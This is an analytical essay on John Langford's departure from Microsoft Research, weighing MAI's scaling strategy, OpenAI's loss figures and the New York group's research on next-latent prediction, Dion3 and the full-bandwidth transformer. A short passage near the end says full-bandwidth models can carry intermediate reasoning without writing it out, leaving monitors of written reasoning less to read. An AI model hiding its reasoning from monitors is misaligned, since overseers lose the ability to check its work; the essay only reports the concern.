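The predictability comes from scaling laws. A company can train several small models, plot their loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) against computing power, and extend the curve to estimate fairly well how good a much larger model will be before paying for it. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mentions using loss to forecast in this way in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

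A new architecture has no such curve until someone has paid for a series of training runs, and its value may change with model size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small models, or even do some harm, and become more useful as training runs grow. In his invented example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Other methods lose their advantage as models grow. MAI therefore couldn't tell from the New York group's small models how much computing power the group's methods would save in a large one, and a proper test would have taken computing power from models MAI had promised to deliver.

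O'Shei thinks the decision was shortsighted but commercially understandable. New methods add uncertainty that product organisations rarely want to manage, and a company spending billions on computing clusters will feel safer with methods whose results it can predict.

Microsoft could also wait. The New York group had published its methods, and researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had already experimented with something similar to one of them. If a competitor shows that such a method works in a large model, MAI can adopt it without having spent anything on the ideas that failed. Langford doesn't discuss this option. Its drawback is that the competitor gets the savings first and may keep the important details secret.

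He calls the focus on scaling an "understandable failure mode", in which people faced with two competing ideals, here innovation and size, drop one because compromise is difficult. He argues that a new architecture that could halve the cost of training and running models would be worth an enormous amount to an industry whose investments are approaching a trillion dollars.

The argument can hold even though Microsoft pays only part of the industry's total and the saving is far from certain. To use made-up numbers, suppose a company expects to spend $10 billion on training and running a model, and a method has a one-in-twenty chance of halving that cost. The expected saving is $250 million, so a $100 million test is worth running. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected saving is only $50 million, less than the test would cost. Langford and MAI's leaders could agree on this arithmetic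 and still disagree about the odds, and Langford doesn't estimate the odds or the cost of a test.

I think he is on firmest ground when he objects to scaling *only*.

The argument that scaling brings predictable returns supports putting most of the money into it, but a division of MAI's size could still have set aside a small share to test unproven methods.

### What OpenAI's figures can settle

About two weeks after Langford's post, OpenAI released figures relevant to the wider dispute between scaling and algorithmic research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a test text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so loss is also called "log-perplexity".

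OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling by about 2% a year to about 14%.

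The exact multiple depends on how one draws the lines. METR's range is about four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on the Swedish news site Techkoll. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, includes his objection and the blogger's view that this is possible but doubtful.

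The figures give supporters of scaling some encouragement. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads them as confirmation that pretraining still brings improvements. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. MAI's outlook is similar.

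But the loss figures alone don't show whether better methods or more computing power improved the predictor. To a first approximation, loss depends on the product *A* × *C*, where *C* is the computing power used in training and *A* is the efficiency of the methods and data. Doubling either has the same effect, so a graph of loss against date shows only their combined effect. Separating them requires knowing how much computing power went into each model. Better still, OpenAI could train a model with its 2024 methods on its 2026 budget and compare the results.

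The most likely explanation is a combination of causes. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it had a new model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and could finally use its extra computing power. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

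Anthropic's figures fit it reasonably well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. (The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.) If gw is right, OpenAI needed research before it could scale, much as Patel and Han say of earlier work on model design. That would count against relying on scale alone, and equally against neglecting it.

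Loss also misses much of what makes current models useful. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI measured hardly any lower loss for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. Nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

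This is probably the best evidence for Langford's general view that returns to research are "real and significant". It is weaker evidence for the value of his own group's work, because the New York researchers mostly worked on designing and training the underlying model, whereas OpenAI's gains in those years came from what it did with the model afterwards.

### The group's reception at MAI

Langford writes that there was "plenty of evidence" that MAI did not really want the group, but he gives no examples. He also says he could not get new methods considered, but he does not name a method he proposed, who turned it down or why. Outsiders therefore can't check either claim.

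The September notice from Microsoft Research is a weak rebuttal. It described MAI as a "natural fit", but it appeared on the lab's own page and gave the lab's view, so it doesn't show how MAI's leaders felt about their new colleagues.

Langford may also have mistaken what was mainly disorder for indifference. He was in MAI for nine weeks at most. In that time the division had to absorb about 50 people whose director had just taken a job elsewhere, while its existing teams were busy with their own models. Researchers who arrive in such circumstances can easily feel unwanted even if nobody has decided against them. But he had been at Microsoft for fourteen years and through at least a few reorganisations, so he presumably made some allowance for this.

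MAI's failure to use the New York group's methods by November is weak evidence of hostility. Nine weeks is far too short for a large developer to adopt a new kind of transformer, because it would have to adapt its training code, test the method in larger models, and make sure the result runs efficiently for customers. Seriously considering the methods would have taken much less time, since it requires only a few meetings and perhaps a modest experiment. If the group did not get even that, Langford had a reasonable complaint.

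MAI could have answered him with his own reason for helping to found AI Frontiers, that nobody should believe in an idea until it has been compared with a strong baseline. The lab's shared code gave his group such comparisons for small models, but MAI needed evidence about large ones, which only an organisation with a great deal of computing power could produce. The group therefore had to persuade MAI to support the test before it had the evidence needed to persuade MAI fully.

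### Why he did not return to MSR

Langford "chatted with folks a bit" about going back to MSR, but doesn't say whether anyone offered him a position. His first reservation was that he did not want to be at a company where his research had "no path to real use". He thought that if he could not persuade MAI from inside the division, his chances of doing so from MSR would be quite small.

This is plausible for his kind of research. A new training objective or architecture is useful to people who train large models, who at Microsoft were mainly in MAI. A researcher in MSR would have had to convince the same leaders from outside MAI. He might have had more freedom to collect evidence in MSR, but AI Frontiers had often been short of computing power even before the move.

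That description is less convincing for MSR in general. AI Frontiers released AutoGen and the Phi models while it was part of MSR, and outside developers could use them without waiting for MAI's approval. Researchers who built tools for agents or small open models could reach users in ways that researchers who wanted to change how Microsoft trained its largest models could not.

Langford's other objection was that MSR had broken its basic deal with researchers. He feared that good work no longer protects a group. The transfer is documented, and outsiders can partly judge the lab's work from its papers and software, but his view about what protects a group is a prediction from one case. He qualified it with "as far as I can tell" and added that Microsoft could become attractive for research again if the people in control developed "a little bit more wisdom".

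### Other leavers and Microsoft's response

Ece Kamar's reasons for leaving may have been different. Turing announced her appointment before or within a few days of the lab's move, so she almost certainly didn't spend weeks in MAI trying to get new methods accepted. At most, the prospect of working there put her off. She was also going from leading a lab to the top technical job at a company, after more than 20 years with the same employer, which would be reason enough for many people.

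Langford says the other founding leaders seem to have reached a "similar conclusion," but he does not attribute his particular complaints to any of them. Even if they all decided to leave, they may have had different reasons.

Peter Lee's departure also should not count as support for Langford's criticism, because he had stopped running MSR half a year before the lab moved into Microsoft AI. Herrera reported that Lee planned to advise a Formula One team on AI after 16 years at Microsoft.

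Microsoft's September notice came too early to be a reply to Langford, and EconoTimes quoted no new comment from the company in mid-November. Microsoft could answer him more effectively by saying whether MAI had tested any of the New York group's methods, and what it found, than by giving a general assurance that MAI values research.

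## What was the research that Langford says could not get used?

Langford names three projects from the New York group: a training objective called next-latent prediction, an optimiser called Dion3, and a new kind of transformer called the full-bandwidth transformer. The researchers published all three with code, so outsiders can judge the work much better than they can judge MAI's response to it. The results are promising, but most come from models with about one billion parameters, and the saving in training cost is smaller than Langford's post implies. The better case for the full-bandwidth transformer is that it gets more out of a fixed amount of data and makes a model of a given size more capable.

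### Next-latent prediction

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The output of the top layer is the model's hidden state at that point in the text, which the model uses to assign a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary training scores only that prediction. Because the model can look back at any earlier token, this training does not specifically push it to keep a compact summary of what it has read.

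Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, gave it one. They trained a small second network alongside the transformer, and each training step went as follows:

1. The transformer reads the text up to token *t* and produces a hidden state, hₜ.
2. It predicts token *t* + 1 from hₜ, as usual.
3. The small network receives hₜ and the true next token, and predicts the transformer's next hidden state, hₜ₊₁.
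4. The training code penalises errors in both predictions. It adds a further penalty if the predicted state would lead to different token probabilities from the real one.

The code holds the real hₜ₊₁ fixed as a target. Otherwise the transformer might produce nearly the same hidden state every time, which would make the small network's task trivial.

Teoh and colleagues proved that if training achieved both aims perfectly, each hidden state would contain everything in the past text that helps to predict the rest. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a summary a belief state. The proof uses hₜ to get the probabilities of the next token, then hₜ and that token to get hₜ₊₁, and so on to the end of the text. Real training is never perfect, so the theorem explains why the method might work but doesn't show how well it works.

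One of the tests used random taxi routes through Manhattan. The ordinary transformer and the new one both learned to predict legal turns with 100% accuracy, but when the researchers forced random detours on them, the ordinary model produced a valid route 85% of the time and the new one 95%. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 54.8%, and to 58.7% when the small network was trained to predict eight steps ahead. An existing method that trains a model to predict several future tokens did almost as well with the same eight steps, matching the 95% on taxi detours and reaching 57.3% in Countdown. The new objective had a clearer advantage when predicting only one step ahead, which also takes the least compute.

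Langford writes that the objective "enables extrapolation". The most direct evidence for this is a test in which a model must track five items as they change places. Teoh and colleagues trained on sequences of 12 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 36. The small network was still more than 95% accurate at 36 tokens, with fewer than half as many parameters as the transformer it learned from. The transformer failed to extrapolate, with or without the new objective. Langford's phrase is therefore accurate for the small network, but readers could easily take it to be about the transformer.

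The gains on ordinary language were slight. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests rose from 58.82% to 59.21% when the small network looked two steps ahead, but was 58.79% when it looked only one step ahead. The new models were also a little worse at next-token prediction, with a perplexity of about 10.9 on held-out text, compared with 10.5. A developer that judges methods by pretraining loss would have counted this against the method.

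Faster generation may be the most useful result for a company. The small network can draft several tokens with little compute, and the transformer then checks the whole draft at once and keeps the part that matches its own predictions. This made generation 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast, depending on the kind of text, while rival methods trained on similar horizons reached at most 1.9 times. Training was as fast as ordinary training with one step of lookahead and about 10% slower with two.

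Teoh and colleagues call the work preliminary. They chose several parts of the objective through small experiments, found that the objective could be sensitive to the choice of optimiser, and expected larger models to need a more powerful helper network than the one they tested.

### Dion3

Dion3 addresses the cost of training and doesn't change the model's design. During training, the computer repeatedly calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Leading models take millions of GPU-hours to train, according to *Dion* (2025), an early paper in the series. An optimiser that needs fewer steps, or less computation per step, can therefore save a lot of money.

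For about a decade, most large-scale training relied on Adam, which adjusts every parameter separately. *Dion2* (2025) describes Muon, introduced in 2024, as a compelling alternative that some developers of leading models had already adopted. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and keeps a running total of its recent gradients, called the momentum matrix *M*. A few directions usually dominate *M*, which can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction. Muon updates the parameters using *UV*ᵀ instead of *M*, which in effect sets all the strengths to one, so that weak directions also contribute to learning.

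Models trained this way need fewer steps, but each step takes longer. For a square matrix with *n* rows, Adam's computation grows with *n*² and Muon's with *n*³. If the matrix is spread over several chips, Muon also has to gather the pieces first. *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a model with seven billion parameters, Muon's optimiser step took 26 times as long as that of AdamW, the common version of Adam.

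They reduced this to about four times with several changes:

- Muon approximates *UV*ᵀ through repeated multiplications of the full matrix. Dion3 does most of this work on a smaller square matrix. For a matrix four times as wide as it is high, their formulas give about 38*n*³ operations instead of 90*n*³, including a restart partway through that stops rounding errors from growing.
- Many of these smaller matrices are symmetric, so Dion3 computes one half and copies it to the other.
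- At each step Dion3 updates only some of the rows, typically the quarter with the largest entries. The momentum in the other rows keeps building up until their turn comes.
- It sends matrices of the same shape between chips together. This cut the step time by 35% in one setting with a small model, but by only 2 to 6% in the other three.

Skipping most of the rows slightly improved the loss, though it could easily have made the model worse. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss was about 0.01 lower than with a well-tuned version of Muon. At 3 to 14 billion parameters the improvement was 0.011 to 0.027, and it was largest for the largest model. That is encouraging, but these larger models were trained on only 10 billion tokens each. The 14-billion-parameter model therefore had less than one token per parameter, far too few for a finished model. Amsel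 and colleagues had not set out to improve the loss and said that further work would have to show how general the effect was.

The optimiser step became up to six times as fast, but most training time goes into running the model and computing the gradients. Amsel and colleagues cite estimates that Muon's step takes between 1% and 17% of total training time. Making it six times as fast would remove five-sixths of that time and shorten the whole run by about 1% to 14%. Developers that have already arranged their models and hardware around Muon, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did, would probably be near the lower end of that range.

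Of the three projects, Dion3 would have been the easiest for MAI to try, because it comes as a ready-made software package and doesn't affect how the finished model works. But it would save MAI money only if MAI trained with Muon or a similar optimizer, and even then it would cut the cost by far less than half. Langford's argument about halving costs rests on the full-bandwidth transformer.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

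When a transformer processes a new token, each layer can use only the representations of earlier tokens from the same depth. The lower layers cannot access the more refined representations that the upper layers have already computed. Only the chosen token goes from the top of the stack back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most 17 bits of information, while the hidden state at the top consists of 1,536 numbers. To process an intermediate result further, the model has to write it out in words or compute it again.

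Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, fed the hidden state back as well. The first idea came from the work on next-latent prediction, which suggested that one could train a model with such a loop without processing the text one token at a time. In their design, the input at step *t* is

(*W*ᴴhₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳeₜ),

where hₜ₋₁ is the top hidden state from the previous step and eₜ represents the latest token. The two *W*s are matrices that the model learns. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token thus acts as a set of dials that determine how much of each part of the previous state gets through.

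This costs almost nothing when the model is generating text, because it already has the previous hidden state. On one Nvidia H100 chip, speed fell by 2.3%. Training is harder. A standard transformer can process every position in a training text at once, but here each position needs the result from the one before. Wang and colleagues got round this with repeated passes:

1. Run the model over the whole text in the ordinary way and keep the hidden state at every position.
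2. Shift these states one place to the right, so that each token is paired with the state just before it, and combine the two.
3. Run the model again on the combined inputs, at all positions at once.
4. Sometimes do this a third time, and penalise prediction errors on every pass.

Each extra pass takes about as much compute as the first, so they trained normally for the first 75% of the run and added passes only in the last 25%.

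The loop has to stay stable for hundreds of tokens in use, although training covers only a few passes. In a run on 200 billion tokens, a model trained without any three-pass batches became unstable. When 3% of the training batches used three passes, the model stayed stable even over 1,000 passes. The same recipe did not keep the model stable at 400 billion tokens. The researchers could fix this either by using four passes instead of three in the short final stage of training, or by using three passes throughout the last quarter. They did not know exactly why so few passes were enough.

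They compared the resulting models with standard ones of the same size, after further training on longer texts and on following instructions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For the coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, a model had three attempts at each problem. The full-bandwidth model can read the prompt once or twice, with feedback the second time.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, prompt read once | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, prompt read twice | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
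|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

In all four tests, the full-bandwidth model beat the standard model trained on the same text. When it read the prompt twice, it also beat the trillion-token model in three of them. Some of these differences are small. For example, 1.4 points on MATH-500 is only seven problems. The trillion-token run also used batches four times as large, which may have affected how much it learned from each token. Wang and colleagues found little difference between the designs on tests of following instructions and writing.

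They estimate that, overall, full-bandwidth models match or approach standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. They did not list a 600-billion-token model among the baselines in these tests, so the estimate seems to summarise several comparisons. They reported a considerably larger advantage in some tests. For example, when the full-bandwidth model read the prompt two or three times, it matched the validation loss of a standard model trained on twice as many tokens.

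The base model also tended to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning. When asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, it wrote down 0.274 and answered 4, while the same model without feedback did long division. The effect was weaker after the model was trained to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that it learned to spell everything out again from the training examples, which ordinary models had written.

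### What the saving comes to

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For a standard model with one billion parameters, training on 400 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, and training on 600 billion takes 3.6 × 10²¹. If the new design could get the result of the longer run from the shorter one without extra operations, training would take a third fewer operations.

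But the extra passes are not free. Wang and colleagues count them as if the model had read more tokens, which gives the following totals:

| Training run, 1 billion parameters | Tokens read | Equivalent tokens with extra passes | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 400 billion | 400 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| Full-bandwidth, mostly two passes in the last quarter | 400 billion | 512 billion | 3.1 × 10²¹ |
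| Full-bandwidth, three passes in the last quarter | 400 billion | 600 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| Standard | 600 billion | 600 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ |

With the schedule that uses less compute, the saving shrinks from 33% to about 15%, but that schedule became unstable at 400 billion tokens. The version with four passes in the final stage was stable and would use about 1.31 times as much compute as ordinary training, reducing the saving to about 13%. With three passes throughout the last quarter, the saving disappears. The measured times are slightly worse than these compute estimates. One step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three, so the two schedules in the table would take about 1.30 and 1.53 times as long as ordinary training.

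In the more favourable comparison, the model matches a standard one trained on 800 billion tokens. Training that standard model would take 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, and even the most compute-intensive of these schedules would take 25% fewer. In use, the model would have to read each prompt more than once, which adds to the computation needed to serve it.

Developers can run short of text as well as computing power, though. On the 1.5 estimate, the new design needs 400 billion tokens instead of 600 billion, which could be valuable to a company that has already used most of the good text it can get. The finished model also performs better than a standard model of its size and costs about the same to run.

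### Recycler and the model twice the size

Langford's larger claim is about Recycler, a design from ByteDance's research group, Seed. He thinks its experiments suggest that a design of this kind might perform about as well as a standard model twice as large. He doesn't say how large the models were or whether the comparison was based on loss, reasoning tests or something else. He words the claim cautiously, and the figure is best treated as his reading of ByteDance's results.

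A model with half the parameters needs half as many operations for each token, both in training and in use. If the result held for large models, training would take 25 to 36% less computation, after accounting for the extra passes in Wang and colleagues' schedules. The saving in use would be close to the half that Langford mentions.

*Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Recycler works and reports tests of a very similar design. Recycler also sends the top hidden state back to the bottom of the stack, but it adds a transformed version of that state to the token's representation instead of using the token as a set of dials. The team, from the University of Hong Kong and Yale, was developing a third design, in which every layer can read the deeper layers' results from the previous token. To see whether it was better, they also trained full-bandwidth models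 and models with only a Recycler-style connection.

Their work is the clearest outside test of the New York group's idea, and it confirms that feedback helps. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the full-bandwidth design lowered the loss by 0.013, the Recycler-style connection by 0.019, and their own design by 0.024. They had an interest in beating the older methods, but they trained the full-bandwidth transformer with the recipe that gave it the lower loss.

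The gains were much smaller than a doubling in size would suggest. A model with 2.6 billion parameters, which was also trained on about 70% more text, had a loss 0.118 lower than the standard model with 1.6 billion. Based on the team's estimates of the effect of extra text, roughly 0.04 of this came from the text and 0.08 from the larger model. The Recycler-style connection achieved about a quarter of that 0.08, which by this rough calculation is equivalent to making the model 10 to 15% larger.

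That doesn't refute ByteDance's result. Xiong and colleagues switched on feedback only for the last quarter of training, and they used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a small part of their parameters for each token. Feedback may also help more with reasoning than the average loss shows. Adding full-bandwidth feedback to their largest model raised its score on one set of arithmetic problems from 36.4% to 39.4% but hardly changed its average on common-sense questions. Still, Langford's sentence alone isn't enough evidence to base a budget on "twice the size."

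### Would it work in the largest models?

The full-bandwidth transformer's gain did not shrink as Xiong and colleagues tested larger models. The architecture lowered the loss by 0.013 to 0.014 in models with 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 billion parameters, while training compute rose about sevenfold across those sizes. This is encouraging, but the largest model activated only 162 million parameters per token, so the results are weak evidence of how the architecture would perform in models hundreds of times larger.

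At 1.6 billion parameters, the full-bandwidth design helped as much as 18% more training text would have, well below the 50% that Wang and colleagues estimated. Using two passes in the last quarter of training takes about 25% more compute, so a developer with enough text would have done slightly better by training the standard model for longer.

Xiong and colleagues' own design helped as much as training on 1.38 times as much text, and needed about the same extra computing power. But when both the model and the supply of new text could grow, they found it only about as efficient as a larger standard model. The full-bandwidth transformer needed about 7% more computing power than their design to reach the same loss. On this evidence, MAI could reasonably have preferred a bigger model if it only wanted the lowest loss for its training budget.

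It would have had less reason to ignore the idea if it was short of text or worried about the cost of serving its models. A larger model costs more every time someone uses it, while feedback adds very little to that cost. Suleyman had told his staff to care about the cost of serving models. Xiong and colleagues also found that a layer somewhat below the top was a better source of feedback than the top layer, so there was probably room to improve the New York design without making it much more expensive.

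Several practical problems would remain. Reinforcement learning often requires a model to score answers written by a slightly different version of itself. An ordinary transformer can score a whole answer at once, but a transformer with feedback has to go through it token by token to get an exact score. Wang and colleagues found that three passes gave a good approximation, but they had not tested it in reinforcement learning. Their design also doesn't work with the usual way of generating several tokens at once, because each token depends on the hidden state of the one before. They suggest that next-latent prediction might solve this by drafting the hidden states too.

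Full-bandwidth models also have a safety drawback. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. A full-bandwidth model can pass on more of its intermediate work without putting it into words, so a monitor may have less to read. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose tools that read the hidden states directly, but they did not build one.

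## What do the exits show about Microsoft Research?

The departures of Ece Kamar and John Langford are weak evidence that Microsoft Research (MSR) is in decline, because people leave healthy labs too. The transfer of AI Frontiers is better evidence, because it moved about 50 people who worked on AI models and agents out of MSR, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced anything to replace them.

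O'Shei drew the much broader conclusion that exploratory work in a corporate lab cannot survive without a clear route into products, and that research teams lose their standing once product divisions decide that scaling is enough. Langford's account of the New York group's experience fits this. But MSR had survived for 35 years while doing a good deal of research that had no such route. Most of the facts about the exits would be at least as likely if MSR were healthy, so they do not show that something has changed.

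### What MSR lost

Apart from the people, the most important loss may be the maintenance of the training code that AI Frontiers shared with the rest of MSR. Langford described this code in an October keynote at COLM, a conference on language models, a month before he announced his exit. It trains models at "edge scale", which usually means small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

Researchers in MSR can probably still use the version of the training code they had in September. But training code becomes outdated quickly as chips and methods change, and most of the people who wrote it presumably went to MAI or left. Neither Langford nor Microsoft has said whether MSR will get later versions. Without them, a researcher in Redmond or Montreal with a clever idea about training would eventually have no strong baseline to compare it with, which is the problem Langford thought MSR had in 2023.

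Langford also writes that there will be no internships with his former colleagues in the coming year. Interns did some of the lab's main work. The Dion3 paper's first-named author, Noah Amsel, appears to have been an intern. The data behind Microsoft Research's July page for the lab included an account in his name with the "t-" prefix typical of interns, along with at least five other such accounts. Labs also often hire their former interns, so the gap could affect recruitment for some years. Langford was writing only about AI Frontiers, though, and other MSR labs may take as many interns as before.

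A healthy MSR would probably try to make up for these losses, for instance by appointing people to maintain the training code or starting a new group to work on models. If MSR were weakening, it would be more likely to leave such research to MAI. There is no public sign yet of which it has chosen.

### AutoGen, Phi and Fara

AutoGen's decline as an active project began before the move. By 28 August it was in "community-managed maintenance mode", according to *Microsoft Research*, a profile by AI Engineer, which organises conferences for AI developers. This means people keep the software working but don't plan major new features. AutoGen's repository already pointed developers with new projects to Microsoft Agent Framework.

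So MAI's leaders can't have caused this by neglecting the lab after September. It may even have been a success for MSR if Microsoft's product teams carried AutoGen's ideas into Agent Framework, as MSR has long promised its research would do. It would reflect less well on MSR if the product teams had built a rival and AutoGen had run out of developers. The advice to switch to Agent Framework makes a planned succession more likely. It also gave companies building on AutoGen a reason to look for an alternative before Langford's post appeared.

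The Phi and Fara projects were still active in the summer. The lab published the Fara-1.5 paper in June and an article on 15 July about training small language models to negotiate better. No new version of Phi or Fara seems to have come out since the move.

Less than three months without a new model is not unusual. Microsoft released the first Fara model in November 2025 and its successor about seven months later, so at that pace the next would not be due until early 2027. Developers can also still use the models already released.

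Even if MAI does well with these projects, MSR will not benefit much. A strong new Fara model from MAI would show that the research had continued after the move, but MSR used to produce results like that and no longer does.

### Turnover before the move

People were leaving AI Frontiers well before September 2026. In July, Microsoft Research listed five alumni of the lab: Rajan Chari, Victor Dibia, Dylan Foster, Andrey Kolobov and Paul Mineiro. Dibia gave a talk under Microsoft Research's name at a 2025 AI Engineer conference, so he must have left the lab no more than about a year and a half before the move.

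Five is probably an undercount. The data behind the July page also contained a longer list of account names, apparently used to sort people. It included 34 accounts that appeared under neither "Team" nor "Alumni". A few of these seem to belong to interns, a contractor, or current members with an older account, which leaves nearly 30. Some of these people may have only collaborated with the lab, and others may have changed teams within Microsoft.

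If most of them were former members, the lab lost perhaps ten to twelve people a year, including the five alumni, or between a fifth and a quarter of its staff. This is a rough estimate from leftover data, but it gives some idea of the normal rate. At that rate, two or three people would leave in an ordinary three months, so the number of confirmed exits in the autumn, two, is not unusual, but the seniority of the people who left is.

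Langford says that he and the other founding leaders all reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, which would be much harder to explain by ordinary turnover. Suppose there were only three founding leaders, including him, and each had a 25% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that a given one would leave within six months is about 13%, and the chance that all three would do so independently is about one in 400. Colleagues who founded a lab together don't make such decisions independently, but if Langford is right, they probably had a common reason, and the move is the obvious candidate. That would be evidence that the reorganisation was badly received, but not that researchers in MSR's other labs also wanted to leave.

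Sébastien Bubeck, one of the people whose account names remained in the page's data, was a leading figure in the work on Phi and left Microsoft for OpenAI in 2024. He was in Microsoft GenAI by January of that year, so his exit is evidence about how well Microsoft as a whole keeps its AI researchers, rather than about MSR. Microsoft still released Phi-4 that December, after he had left. A project with enough people can outlast a well-known leader, which is some reason for hope about Fara.

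### Competition for researchers

Even labs with far more computing power than AI Frontiers have trouble keeping their best-known people. Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that Google DeepMind lost two prominent researchers within days in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped build Google's early chatbot LaMDA, announced that he was joining OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, then announced that he was joining Anthropic. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, had recently left to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

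DeepMind has also lost researchers, but it is not a clear example of a healthy lab, so its losses don't show that exits like those from AI Frontiers mean nothing. Kahn did not think DeepMind's losses were harmless. Current and former employees described it to him as bureaucratic and risk-averse, and he thought it might be falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors were worried too, and Google's shares fell by more than 5% on the Monday after the announcements. Competition for talent and internal problems can both lead researchers to leave, and each makes the other worse.

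Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had said publicly why he was leaving. Kahn doubted that money was the main reason, although both OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public. Shazeer was already very rich, and Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, thought Jumper would move only for a better scientific opportunity. Science also seemed to have become less of a priority at DeepMind after ChatGPT.

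If Kahn is right, Jumper, like Langford, had other interests and left after his employer put more of its effort into its main models. The problem would then be common to large AI companies rather than specific to MSR.

Shazeer's history is an even closer parallel. He first left Google in frustration because the company was slow to turn LaMDA into a product, and Langford likewise complains that he could not get his work into use. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 through a deal to license technology from his startup, Character.ai, for a reported $2.7 billion, which shows how expensive it can be for a company to misjudge work it already has. However, few researchers are worth nearly that much to a former employer, and the New York group's methods are much less proven than chatbots are now.

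Competition from other employers explains Kamar's exit better than Langford's. She left for a top job at another company, and employers make such offers with or without a reorganisation. Langford blamed the lab's move into Microsoft AI, although outside offers may have made it easier for him to leave. If other members of the lab left, their destinations could help explain why. Several departures to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would suggest that rivals had outbid Microsoft, while departures to universities would fit better with a complaint about research.

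### Peter Lee

Peter Lee seems to have left for a personal reason, not in protest. He and Ryan Roslansky, another senior Microsoft executive, announced their departures in the same week (Stiffler, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, 1 October 2026).

He later told Herrera that he planned to join the Mercedes Formula 1 team as an AI adviser, probably for one year with an option for a second. He would use AI on physics problems for the car, help departments share data, build predictive models, and advise on how the sport's regulators might govern AI. Lee said he had raced karts when he was young and had "always wanted to be a racer".

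Independent evidence supports the motive Lee gave for leaving. *Microsoft’s top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream* (Bishop, 2026) links to a 2025 GeekWire article, published long before AI Frontiers moved, about Lee's hobby of converting classic cars to electric power.

Herrera placed the exit in a "wave of departures" from Microsoft in 2026. The others he named were Roslansky, the communications chief Frank X. Shaw, the gaming chief Phil Spencer, and Rajesh Jha, who ran experiences and devices. None of them worked in MSR. Their exits suggest a good deal of change at the top of Microsoft, but they don't show whether MSR was thriving.

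The departures of Lee, Kamar and Langford from Microsoft could make it harder for MSR to build another organised AI lab, whatever their reasons for leaving. All three were among the people who knew best why MSR had wanted one in 2023.

### The rest of MSR

MSR under Igor Tsyganskiy is much larger than the lab it lost, so the best evidence about its health would come from the groups that remain. But some of that evidence would look almost the same whether MSR was healthy or weakening.

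| Evidence | If MSR is healthy | If MSR is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by its head | Praise for basic research and useful results | Much the same praise |
| Other labs | They keep hiring, publishing and taking interns | Microsoft closes them, shrinks them or moves them to product divisions |
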